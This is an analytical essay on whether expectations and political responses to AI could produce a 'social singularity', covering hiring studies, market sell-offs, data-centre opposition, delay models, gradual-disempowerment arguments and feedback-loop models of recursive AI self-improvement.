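Firms with early and late reviews read the same forecasts about AI, so general expectations can't explain the difference between them. Adopting Copilot reduced hiring. This may be because it had already saved work, or because managers expected it to save work once they had paid for it, but the study doesn't show which. It also found that wider contractions explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. Among firms that never adopted Copilot during the study, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent between January 2022 and December 2024. Some of those firms may have been waiting for better AI, but higher interest rates would also have reduced hiring.

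Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, cite research showing that the jobs most exposed to AI are often ones that people can do from home. The link between AI and lower junior hiring weakens when researchers account for both AI exposure and remote work. One study attributes falling employment among young workers in Germany mainly to the recession.

In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany also asked managers at 1,435 German firms about their plans. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce hiring at their firms over the next two years, especially of entry-level workers. This is direct evidence that the expectation exists, though managers may not act as they predict.

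### What happened when researchers raised expectations

Unlike employment statistics, an experiment can change people's expectations while leaving the technology unchanged. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) reports such an experiment with 1,736 German tax advisory firms, run between November 2024 and April 2025. The researchers asked respondents what share of the main tasks in four occupations could be automated, then showed a random subset of them a government research institute's estimates, which were 100 per cent for tax clerks and 62 per cent for tax advisers. Almost all respondents had guessed too low.

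Respondents who saw the estimates for all four occupations raised their own by an average of 13 percentage points for tax clerks and 9 for tax advisers. They also expected higher profits and planned more training. But they did not change their plans to hire or dismiss people, and job advertisements showed no change in the number of vacancies they posted, so b in the earlier equation was close to zero.

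This is the most direct evidence on anticipatory hiring, and it goes against the idea, but tax advisers may be a special case. German regulations largely fix their fees, so a firm that saves time earns more by taking on more clients. Clerks had been scarce for years, which made it risky to let one go, and half the firms had nine employees or fewer. The estimates also described what computers could already do, and firms might react more strongly to a forecast that the job would be gone in three years, especially if they saw their competitors reacting.

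### Share prices and a work of fiction

Prices react to expectations faster than hiring does. On Sunday 22 February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The essay imagined AI agents replacing so many office workers within two years that consumer spending collapsed. The next day the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell by more than 800 points, or less than 2 per cent. The market commentator DePorre (2026) called the essay the main reason for the selling, although Citrini had clearly stated that it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

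A scenario can move prices even when investors think it very unlikely. Suppose a company would lose half its value if the scenario came true. If investors raise their estimate of the scenario's probability from 2 to 6 per cent, the company's shares should fall by about 2 per cent. An investor who doesn't believe the scenario at all may also sell because they expect others to.

Investors were already nervous when the essay appeared. Earlier that month, the AI executive Matt Shumer had compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached most Americans, in an essay of his own that had 85 million views, according to Fortune (2026). A writer at TheStreet Pro noted that the financial press spent most of that Monday blaming the fall on President Trump's attempts to preserve his tariffs, but thought that fears about AI had done more of the damage. Separating the two causes would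 require comparing companies that the scenario threatened with companies that depended on imports.

The evidence for an effect of anticipation is stronger here than in the job market. The essay contained no new technology, so whatever part of the fall in share prices it caused was a response to an imagined future, though the size of that part is uncertain. The episode is also well short of sense (d), because a one-day fall in share prices doesn't redirect AI unless it changes what companies build or what governments allow. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days, arguing that the essay ignored basic economics.

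The sell-off of November 2026 was much larger. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by 5.5 per cent, which left it about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web. The fear had largely reversed since February, when investors worried that AI would work so well that it ruined its customers. Reuters reported that they now worried about how companies would finance their spending on AI and whether it would pay off. People who sell shares because AI may disappoint are hardly treating the singularity as inevitable, and prices can fall from a record for ordinary reasons. Investors also worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. That part of the sell-off was clearly anticipatory, since the new Congress would not meet until January, but investors were anticipating a political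 response to AI rather than advanced AI itself.

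## Do political and institutional responses speed change up or slow it down?

The investors who sold shares around the November 2026 midterms expected politicians to slow the construction of data centres. Such a response is negative feedback, and it can keep a society stable if it comes early enough. In sense (c) of "social singularity", by contrast, change outruns collective decisions. Politicians can also speed change up by supporting the technology.

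### How far behind is a late rule?

If the computing capacity available for AI doubled every 7 months, and officials took two years to gather facts, consult and draft a rule, capacity would grow by a factor of 2^(24/7), or about 11, before the rule took effect. The factor would be 3.3 with a one-year delay and about 380 with a five-year delay.

Those factors are large, but they don't amount to a singularity. If the doubling time and the delay both stay the same, a rule made in 2036 will be out of date by the same factor of 11 as a rule made in 2026. Sense (c) requires the factor to keep rising, which happens only if capacity doubles faster or lawmakers take longer. If the doubling time fell to three and a half months, a rule based on two-year-old facts would apply to about 116 times the capacity that officials had studied.

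European lawmakers postponed many of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. At the assumed pace, capacity would grow almost fivefold in those 16 months.

Some rules also go out of date more slowly than others. A law requiring a person to review every refusal of a welfare benefit works equally well however many chips exist, but a law that sets a numerical threshold goes out of date sooner. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a threshold that looked very high when negotiators chose it. But the European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, which removes much of the delay in updating it.

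### Why a late response can be a harsh one

Late negative feedback can overshoot, because people go on correcting a problem after it has gone. The simplest model is

dx/dt = −kx(t − τ)

Here x is how many more data centres there are than the public will accept, k is how strongly officials respond, and τ is the age of the figures they respond to.

Suppose a country has 100 too many data centres, and officials remove them at a yearly rate of half the excess shown in their figures (k = 0.5). If the figures are current, the excess shrinks smoothly towards zero. If the figures are two years old, the excess is gone after two years, but the figures still show 100 too many, so officials keep cutting. By year four the country has 50 too few. The swings between shortage and excess then shrink towards zero. If officials respond twice as strongly (k = 1) with the same delay, the shortage reaches 150,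 and every later swing is larger than the one before.

The outcome depends on the strength of the response (k) multiplied by its delay (τ). Below about 0.37, the system doesn't overshoot. Between 0.37 and 1.57 it overshoots but settles down, and above 1.57 the swings grow. The system can therefore remain stable under a slow response if it is mild enough, or a strong one if it is prompt enough. Political responses may tend to be both slow and strong, since people who have complained for years without result often demand more than they would have accepted at the start.

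Another assumption in the equation is that officials respond in proportion to the problem from the first day. In practice, many do nothing until enough voters object, so the correction can come after a long delay.

### Would people notice that they were losing influence?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the correction might never come. They reason that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. This dependence is visible in voting and consumer choice, but it also exists because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. If AI does all this work more cheaply, the dependence weakens, even if AI capability rises only gradually and no AI system seeks power. Their main precedent is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue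 and can be less responsive to its citizens.

"Gradual Disempowerment" considers the objection that people would notice the process and stop it. It argues that each remedy relies on another part of society that is under the same pressure. For example, if AI takes people's wages, a government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. People would then depend on the government for money, but the government would have less reason to please them because it would no longer depend on their taxes.

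Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another path to a similar end, in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses each do limited damage but together weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The collapse would fit sense (b), because a small cause would destroy institutions after a long, gradual decline.

Jedlička complains that nobody in such scenarios pushes back, and these two papers are his main targets. He points out that disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The workers whom AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier victims of automation, and psychologists have found that people try to restore a freedom they feel is threatened. Jedlička also doubts that the loss of influence would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and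 colleagues expect. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures, so AI would probably spread through them at different speeds and with different results.

This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh does describe resistance, but argues that it makes matters worse because governments respond with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss many correcting loops, and much of their paper is about how AI could disable them. Their best argument is that competition may cause companies that keep people in charge to lose to those that don't. Similarly, a country that gives up some of AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind, until the most powerful economies are the ones whose people have the least say. Jedlička treats differences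 between countries as a reason to doubt the scenario, but if this argument is right, those differences could help bring it about. A government with automated police and soldiers would also have less to fear from protest, since it would no longer need officers who might refuse an order.

Even attempts to reduce institutional delay could contribute to this process. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. A government could cut its two-year delay to two weeks by letting AI systems draft and approve its rules. The rules would keep up with events, but people would have little part in making collective decisions.

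Much therefore depends on timing. Resistance has to become effective while governments still need their citizens, and in 2026 they plainly did.

### Data centres as a test

The American campaign against data centres, the large buildings that house AI chips, started slowly. According to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), local opposition led developers to cancel two projects in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025. S&P Global reports that the turning point came in the second quarter of 2025, when Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, found 20 delayed or cancelled projects worth about $100 billion, more than it had previously found since 2023.

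Data center projects met even more opposition the next year. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. One count found fewer outright cancellations that quarter, at least 20, and put the value of cancellations over three years at $85 billion. Later estimates are much higher. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites the research service Heatmap Pro's estimate of at least $260 billion in cancellations in the first nine months of the year, about half of them between July and September. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives only $64 billion for July to September. Only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment, and trackers may define cancellation differently, so the upward trend is more reliable than any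 of the totals.

The movement against data centres seems to have grown by positive feedback. Towns copied one another's tactics, and each success showed the next town that it could win. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion in Q1* (Stan, 2026) reports that the number of opposition groups doubled to 833, in 49 states. Opinion changed equally fast. In the summer of 2025, Americans were roughly split over having a data centre nearby, but by August 2026, 75 per cent would oppose one, Random Lengths News reports.

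State governments followed within months. Legislators in 14 states proposed moratoriums, and Maine's failed by a single vote. New York imposed one in July (Zafar, 2026, *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*). Texas, which has a Republican governor, paused some permits and grid connections in August. By September, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), some local and state governments were acting before any developer had proposed a project. For these governments the delay had disappeared, which is the opposite of what sense (c) predicts.

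In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) found that after the elections, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had promised or already imposed a pause on data centers. Those states hold 159 gigawatts of planned capacity, 41 per cent of the national total. But most of the candidates promised a pause only until they had written new rules, and several will have to bargain with legislatures that the other party controls.

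All this had a surprisingly small effect on construction. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses satellite images to record when builders start on foundations and steel. Developers started 8.4 gigawatts between July and September, 28 per cent less than in the record spring quarter. In October they started 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly figure ever. Three very large buildings made up more than a third of October's total, and if work on them had begun a month earlier, the summer decline would have been 14 per cent. Developers now have 58 gigawatts under construction, nearly as much as the 65 already operating.

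One reason for the gap is that cancellations usually come before construction. Uptime Institute's *UII UPDATE 472* (2026) places them mainly in the land-buying, zoning and planning stages. Developers also announce far more than they build, so opponents can stop many plans without reducing the amount of building. Thomas's figures imply about 390 gigawatts of planned capacity, which would take ten years to start building at the pace of the past twelve months.

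Political opposition sometimes fails to stop even projects that are still being planned. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later (Fortune, 2026). The campus will serve Oracle and OpenAI, and it includes one of October's three very large buildings.

The campaign is good evidence against the view that society is passive, because people noticed, organised across party lines and changed the policy of large states in little more than a year. It is weaker evidence that they would resist the kind of loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because many of them were objecting to something else, such as higher energy bills. Fortune (2026) mentions studies projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 per cent by the end of the decade. In a poll that Uptime Institute cites, support for a new local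 data centre halved if it would add $10 to monthly energy bills. People can also oppose a data centre at a particular site when its permit comes up at a public meeting, but there is usually no such meeting when a company lets AI decide whom to interview or a ministry lets it draft a regulation.

Because the complaints are about electricity and land, the same movement could have arisen even if AI had stopped improving. A data center uses as much power when the AI running in it is mediocre. But companies would have had to keep building data centers, and they might not have if they expected no better AI.

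The campaign doesn't refute the argument that governments may come to need their citizens less. Governors changed course because voters could remove them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that pressure to weaken only after AI has replaced much human work. Competition between places also hasn't had its full effect yet. If nine states pause construction for a year, developers may build in the other 41, or abroad.

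Investors also reacted to the politics, but only slightly. CNA's *Investors cooled on data center stocks in third quarter, filings show* (2026) reports that 138 funds sold all their data-centre shares between July and September, while 119 bought them for the first time. The gap was larger for utilities and power companies, with 212 funds selling all their shares and 96 buying for the first time. The funds don't give their reasons in the filings.

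### Talk, proposals and binding decisions

Concern about AI itself, as opposed to the buildings, rose sharply in September 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* that public attention had surged. Politicians and companies responded in very different ways over the next three months, and counting speeches and laws together can overstate the total response.

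| Response | Kind | What it had changed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's resignation | Talk | Public attention |
| British call for a "Manchester Compact" | Talk | Nothing yet |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposal | Nothing yet |
| Anthropic's training delay | Voluntary decision | One company's next model starts training later |
| New York and Texas pauses | Binding | Some new data centres can't get approval |
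| Postponed EU rules for high-risk AI | Binding | Companies have longer to comply |

The most drastic item is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. If Congress did and the government enforced it, it would probably count as a social singularity in sense (d), where people's expectations become strong enough to redirect the technology.

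On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, risk disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use. Even if every member signs, the agreement will come at least a year after the first warnings in this round, and it would not bind companies until countries passed their own laws. If computing capacity doubles every 7 months, it grows 3.3-fold with each further year.

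Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and the decision took effect the same day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the pause as delaying dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 6 per cent of its length. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its rivals have no duty to wait, so this is a small example of competition weakening a correction. A law that applied to every company would avoid that problem within one country. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that political and regulatory constraints could slow deployment substantially even if AI became technically able to sustain its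 own acceleration.

The binding decisions in the table point in opposite directions. American states restricted data centers sooner than almost anyone had expected, while the European Union postponed rules for AI systems. Perhaps this is because voters can punish a governor for higher electricity bills much more easily than a legislature for a missing technical standard.

### Is any of this a discontinuity?

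Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes tests for telling a singularity from ordinary technological change, and two of them concern institutions. The first is whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, or harm grows faster than oversight. The second is whether law, education and labour markets adapt within years, or change overwhelms them within months.

On the second test, the politics of data centres in 2026 looks like ordinary change happening unusually fast. Residents used zoning hearings, petitions and elections, and officials responded with permits, bills and moratoriums. None of these institutions broke down, and several responded faster than they had the year before. The evidence from Europe is less reassuring, but lawmakers debated and voted on the postponement there, so it was still a collective decision. Sense (c) requires the delay to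 keep growing, but so far it has grown in one place and shrunk in another.

Makrehchi argues that no past upheaval, from the invention of writing to the internet, was a strict singularity, because new norms and institutions eventually absorbed each one. That standard is probably too lenient. The examples include the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, and almost any catastrophe looks governable once the survivors have rebuilt. For sense (c), it matters more whether people could still make effective decisions during the upheaval.

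### When politics moved faster than the machines

A political break without a break in capability would mean that governments abruptly changed course on a technology that had not suddenly become more powerful. Britain's treatment of the Luddites comes fairly close. In 1809 Parliament repealed old laws restricting some of the machines used in the woollen trade. Two years later textile workers in Nottinghamshire began smashing knitting frames, and the revolt spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. By the spring of 1812 Parliament had made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. The state responded within months, so institutional delay can't explain the workers' defeat. By siding with the factory owners, the state removed an obstacle to machines that already existed.

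Farm labourers did better in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. They destroyed threshing machines across southern England, and although the courts punished them severely, the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. Threshing was done in winter, when labour was cheap and plentiful, so many farmers lost little by giving up their machines. This fits a warning from Kulveit and colleagues that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. Protest may be enough to stop people using AI where it saves them very little, but where it saves them a great deal, opponents would probably need a law and a government willing to enforce it.

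Austrian voters stopped their country from adopting nuclear power. By 1978 Austria's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was built and ready to start. The government held a referendum that November, and 50.5 per cent voted against opening it, a margin of under 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power stations the following month, and the reactor has never run. The technology had not changed between October and December, and the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was still several months away.

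A very small cause had a large and lasting effect here, as in sense (b), but it didn't remake Austria's institutions. The government that lost the referendum won a larger majority at the next election, and neighbouring countries kept building reactors. The equivalent for AI would be a large country voting narrowly to shut down data centres already in operation, in a month when no new model had appeared.

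The later a correction comes, the more of society it is likely to disrupt. Austrians had never used electricity from the Zwentendorf nuclear plant when they voted against it, so they lost only the money they had spent on it. A country that stopped using AI after its banks and hospitals had come to depend on it would have to rebuild them in a hurry, which would probably be much more disruptive.

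## Can social feedback set off runaway growth in AI capability?

An upheaval in sense (d), where expectations redirect AI, could speed AI up as well as slow it down, because customers and investors pay for the chips that AI research runs on. If it sped AI up enough, it might start the self-sustaining acceleration that most accounts of a technological singularity require, and the social event would then have caused the technological one.

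### The strength of a loop

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. Suppose that making AI 1 per cent more capable speeds up research on algorithms by 0.3 per cent, and that making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient makes AI 2 per cent more capable. The loop's strength is then 0.3 × 2, or 0.6. A 1 per cent gain in AI capability from outside the loop leads to further gains of 0.6 per cent, 0.36 per cent, 0.22 per cent and so on, and the total approaches 2.5 per cent. If the strength were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last, and progress would keep accelerating without new inputs.

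AI research has several such loops, and their strengths add up. In simplified notation, progress sustains its own acceleration if

ab/(1 − d) + ty + bey/(1 − d) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity:

- a: how much more capable AI speeds up research on algorithms
- b: how much more efficient algorithms raise AI's capability
- d: how much past improvements in algorithms speed up further ones
- y: how much more capable AI raises economic output
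- t: how much more computing power and data for training raise capability
- e: how much more computing power for research speeds up work on algorithms

The first term represents the core loop, in which AI improves the algorithms behind the next AI. If ideas become harder to find, d falls, which weakens the first and third terms.

The second term represents feedback through the economy. More capable AI raises output, some of which pays for more chips and data to train the next model. This loop could work even if nobody improved an algorithm.

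In the third term, the extra output pays for computing power that researchers use to run experiments and AI assistants. This computing is a large part of what laboratories buy. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs.

Output can mean a country's output or the revenue of one AI company. American productivity was still growing at an ordinary rate in late 2026, so y is probably small for the United States. It may be much larger for a single company, since leading laboratories' revenue has roughly tripled each year. Some of that growth, however, comes from customers discovering AI rather than from AI improving.

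If the total stays below 1, economic loops could still make AI improve several times faster without setting off a runaway. With constant elasticities and a steadily growing number of researchers, the model's long-run growth rate is proportional to 1/(1 − total). A total of 0.6 makes capability grow 2.5 times as fast as it would with no feedback, and a total of 0.9 makes it grow ten times as fast.

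### How close is the core loop to the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the core loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They found that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year, so each 1 per cent increase in research effort has produced an increase of roughly 1 per cent in efficiency. Data on past models suggest that b is about 6.5 on this scale. For the core loop to reach 1, each additional point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent.

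The observed rise in engineers' productivity is about 9 per cent for each point AI gains on the index. In early 2025, when coding agents were new, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported working four times as fast, and AI had gained about 16 points. A rise of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, gives that fourfold increase. The core loop's strength is therefore 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

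This estimate could be too high or too low. It relies on engineers judging their own speed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated it. But 9 per cent is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the loop closer to the threshold. Tadepalli's model keeps the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed. It separates gains in capability, which let AI do a larger share of research tasks, from gains in efficiency, which let it do more work per chip on the tasks it can already do.

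Neither having more chips nor having AI that can do more research tasks is enough alone. With Tadepalli's preferred settings, AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited chips, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. But if the chips supplied only as much work as the human researchers, output could at most double, however many tasks AI could do.

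Progress in capability and progress in efficiency each have a rate of return, which is the number of times that kind of progress doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both rates exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of simulations that drew values from the ranges. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of them.

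The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because they address different questions. Cunningham and colleagues measure how much AI has recently helped researchers, while Tadepalli asks what would happen as AI took over more of researchers' work, if past trends continued. With a core loop above 1, progress would run away without help from the rest of society, but with a core loop of 0.6, the economic loops would determine whether it did.

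In Tadepalli's model, the work that AI can do depends on efficiency multiplied by the number of chips, so buying more chips has the same effect as making each chip do more. This suggests that money would help most if efficiency is the weaker of the two, because investors can buy chips to make up for it. This applies only to chips that run AI researchers, because Tadepalli leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

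### When would the economy tip the balance?

Cunningham and colleagues have not calibrated the two economic channels, so any values for them are guesses. With a core loop of 0.6, values of 0.2 and 0.1 would give a total of 0.9, and lasting acceleration would still require more outside inputs. Values of 0.3 and 0.2 would give a total of 1.1, enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration, although AI's work on algorithms could not do so alone.

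Both economic terms are proportional to y, so in the first example society could reach the threshold by making output respond a third more strongly to improvements in AI. This might happen if firms learned to put each new model to work within weeks rather than years.

A single burst of adoption wouldn't have the same effect. If every firm started using today's AI next year, output would rise and fund more chips, so AI would improve faster for a while. But the burst might not change y, which measures how output responds to further improvements.

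*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) draws a similar distinction using a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use to work out whether an infection will spread. The number compares the strength of AI's feedback into research with the rate at which research gets harder. More money, chips or staff can speed up progress without changing this number. So rapid progress doesn't prove that a loop is running away, and a loop that has just passed the threshold may look like ordinary growth at first. This is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' economic channels, in which money arrives because AI has improved, if the money Burtsev describes comes from outside the loop.

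Society can also strengthen the loop without spending more. Burtsev shows that several laboratories can pass the threshold together when none has passed it alone. For example, an improvement at either of two laboratories might lead to 0.8 of a further improvement there and 0.3 at the other, because researchers publish their work, change jobs and share software. Neither laboratory's own loop reaches 1, but together they produce 1.1 new improvements for each old one. If secrecy cut the exchange to 0.1, the total would fall to 0.9. How freely researchers share depends on law and custom, so in principle a change in either could start a runaway that no laboratory would see in its own figures.

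### Feedback between industries

The same calculation applies to whole industries. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

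To test this, they put the elasticities between all the inputs that accumulate into a matrix and find its largest eigenvalue. This is the factor by which a suitably balanced set of gains grows in one pass through the network. For the two laboratories above, the matrix has two entries of 0.8 and two of 0.3, and its largest eigenvalue is 1.1.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. This is a singularity in sense (a), so the six-year figure is only the time by which the model must break down.

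The 5 per cent figure is the most relevant here because it means society might need to change only slightly to supply what the technological explosion required. Most work outside software could stay with people until late in the process. But the simulation starts with software research fully automated, which laboratories had not achieved when the paper appeared in April 2026, and its results don't make that step more likely.

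Physical production could strengthen the feedback further. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough odds that progress would accelerate after AI had taken over the work of improving AI: about 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per cent if AI also designed better chips, and 90 per cent if AI and robots also built the chip factories. The factory loop is the strongest because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and with any improvement in their design they can build more than twice as many.

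These odds leave out regulation and other human obstacles, which is a large omission because the loops with the best odds are also the easiest for society to interrupt. A chip factory needs land, electricity and permits, and opponents can block it as they have blocked data centres. Better algorithms are harder to block because researchers can develop them on chips they already have.

### Computing power bought with expectations

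The equation assumes that spending on chips and data rises in proportion to output. But laboratories spend far more than they earn. According to Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), OpenAI announced about $1 trillion in infrastructure commitments during 2025, about 50 times its annual revenue of roughly $20 billion. An analysis cited in the report put outside funding at 75 per cent of OpenAI's operating costs.

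Larger companies have made similar bets. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that capital spending at five firms was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. They infer the firms' expectations from this spending, and estimate that a single AI boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. The estimate therefore depends on managers' beliefs, which may be too optimistic.

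The belief that AI will be productive can therefore make it more capable before it has earned back the money spent on it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which expected productivity attracts finance, finance pays for infrastructure, and infrastructure makes AI more capable, which sustains the expectation. Companies may also automate more of their work to justify what they have already invested. Adoption would then depend on past expectations as well as on how useful the technology had turned out to be.

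The equation can include investors' moods through s, the percentage by which spending on chips and data rises when output rises by 1 per cent. Both economic terms are proportional to s, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1. If the core loop is 0.6 and the economic terms are 0.2 and 0.1 when s is 1, the total is 0.6 + 0.3s. If excited investors raise s to 1.5, the total becomes 1.05. If they lose confidence and s falls to 0.5, it becomes 0.75. A change of mood could therefore move AI research across the threshold in either direction, even with the same algorithms and chips.

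But s can't stay above 1 forever, because spending on AI would take up a growing share of output. Optimism can start an acceleration, but it can continue only if the economy eventually responds strongly enough to pay for it.

### When a boom leaves something behind

Once the optimism ends, the outcome depends partly on what companies have built by then. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), Caballero models an economy with two stable states, one with little AI capital and one with a lot. As AI capital takes over work, more income goes to its owners, who save a larger share of what they earn. Their savings lower the long-run interest rate, which makes a large stock of capital affordable to maintain. But the economy moves from the low state to the high one only if investors expect too much from AI for a time.

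The period must also last long enough. In the model, capital grows each year by

ψ log q − δ

where q is the market price of capital compared with the cost of replacing it, ψ is how strongly investment responds to that price, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Take a ψ of 0.25 and a δ of 5 per cent, and assume that the economy needs 50 per cent more capital to reach the point of no return. If optimism holds q at 1.6, capital grows by about 7 per cent a year and gets there in six years. If q is 2, it takes just over three years. If investors discover their mistake sooner, the economy falls back to the low state. If they discover it later, share prices fall but the economy still moves to the high state.

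Caballero's investors resemble depositors in a bank run, because a belief can move them from one stable outcome to another. But depositors make their belief true within days by acting on it, while these investors have to be wrong for years. Another difference is that the investors' mistake can leave workers with higher wages, even though workers receive a smaller share of total income.

In this model, each unit of AI capital always does the same amount of work. A temporary belief could therefore transform an economy permanently even if AI capability were frozen. The modeled change takes years, though, which is probably too slow for sense (b). Growth also doesn't run away, because capital stops growing when it reaches the high state. The boom would lead to a technological singularity only if the new capital also made AI better at improving AI.

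*GATE* (2025) connects more of these steps in one simulation. Investment buys computing power, which raises both the number of tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The resulting economic growth pays for more investment. This kind of model can represent growing demand for AI, but a sudden loss of investor confidence is much harder to model.

### Limits on borrowing and the economy

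Loss of investor confidence is the most immediate limit. A laboratory that depends on outside funding has to keep persuading investors, some of whom also profit from its spending. For example, Nvidia invested in OpenAI, and Takshashila Institution reports that OpenAI spent a significant part of the money on Nvidia's chips. Such an arrangement can speed up construction while it lasts, but a disappointment at one company quickly becomes a problem for the other. In November 2026, investors were already worrying about how companies would finance their AI spending.

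The second limit is the size of the economy. Wachter and Wachter's figures imply that the five firms' capital spending has grown by about 49 per cent a year. At that rate, it would equal the whole present output of the United States, roughly $30 trillion a year, in a little over nine years. Long before then, either spending growth would have to slow or AI would have to make the economy grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues describe the first possibility as running "out of GDP".

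AI might escape this limit if returns rose more than in proportion to the money invested. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that reinvestment leads to a singularity only if returns rise this way and the starting amount is above a critical level. For example, suppose that investors hold K units of AI capital, reinvest the 0.1 × K^1.2 units it earns each year, and lose 20 per cent of the capital to wear each year. The capital shrinks if it starts below 32 units, because more wears out than it earns, and grows faster and faster towards infinity if it starts above 32.

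In that example, a wave of optimism that lifted the amount from 30 to 35 units would turn a decline into runaway growth. This would be close to sense (b), where a small cause has a very large effect. But economists usually assume that returns to capital are less than proportional, which would rule this out.

### Physical limits and delay

Runaway growth also requires turning money into working machines. Jafari and colleagues show that limits on electricity, cooling and the movement of data can rule it out, whatever the financial returns. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that slow growth in computing power or data may hold back software progress, because researchers need these resources to train models and test ideas.

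Chips may matter even more if the best algorithms only work on a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

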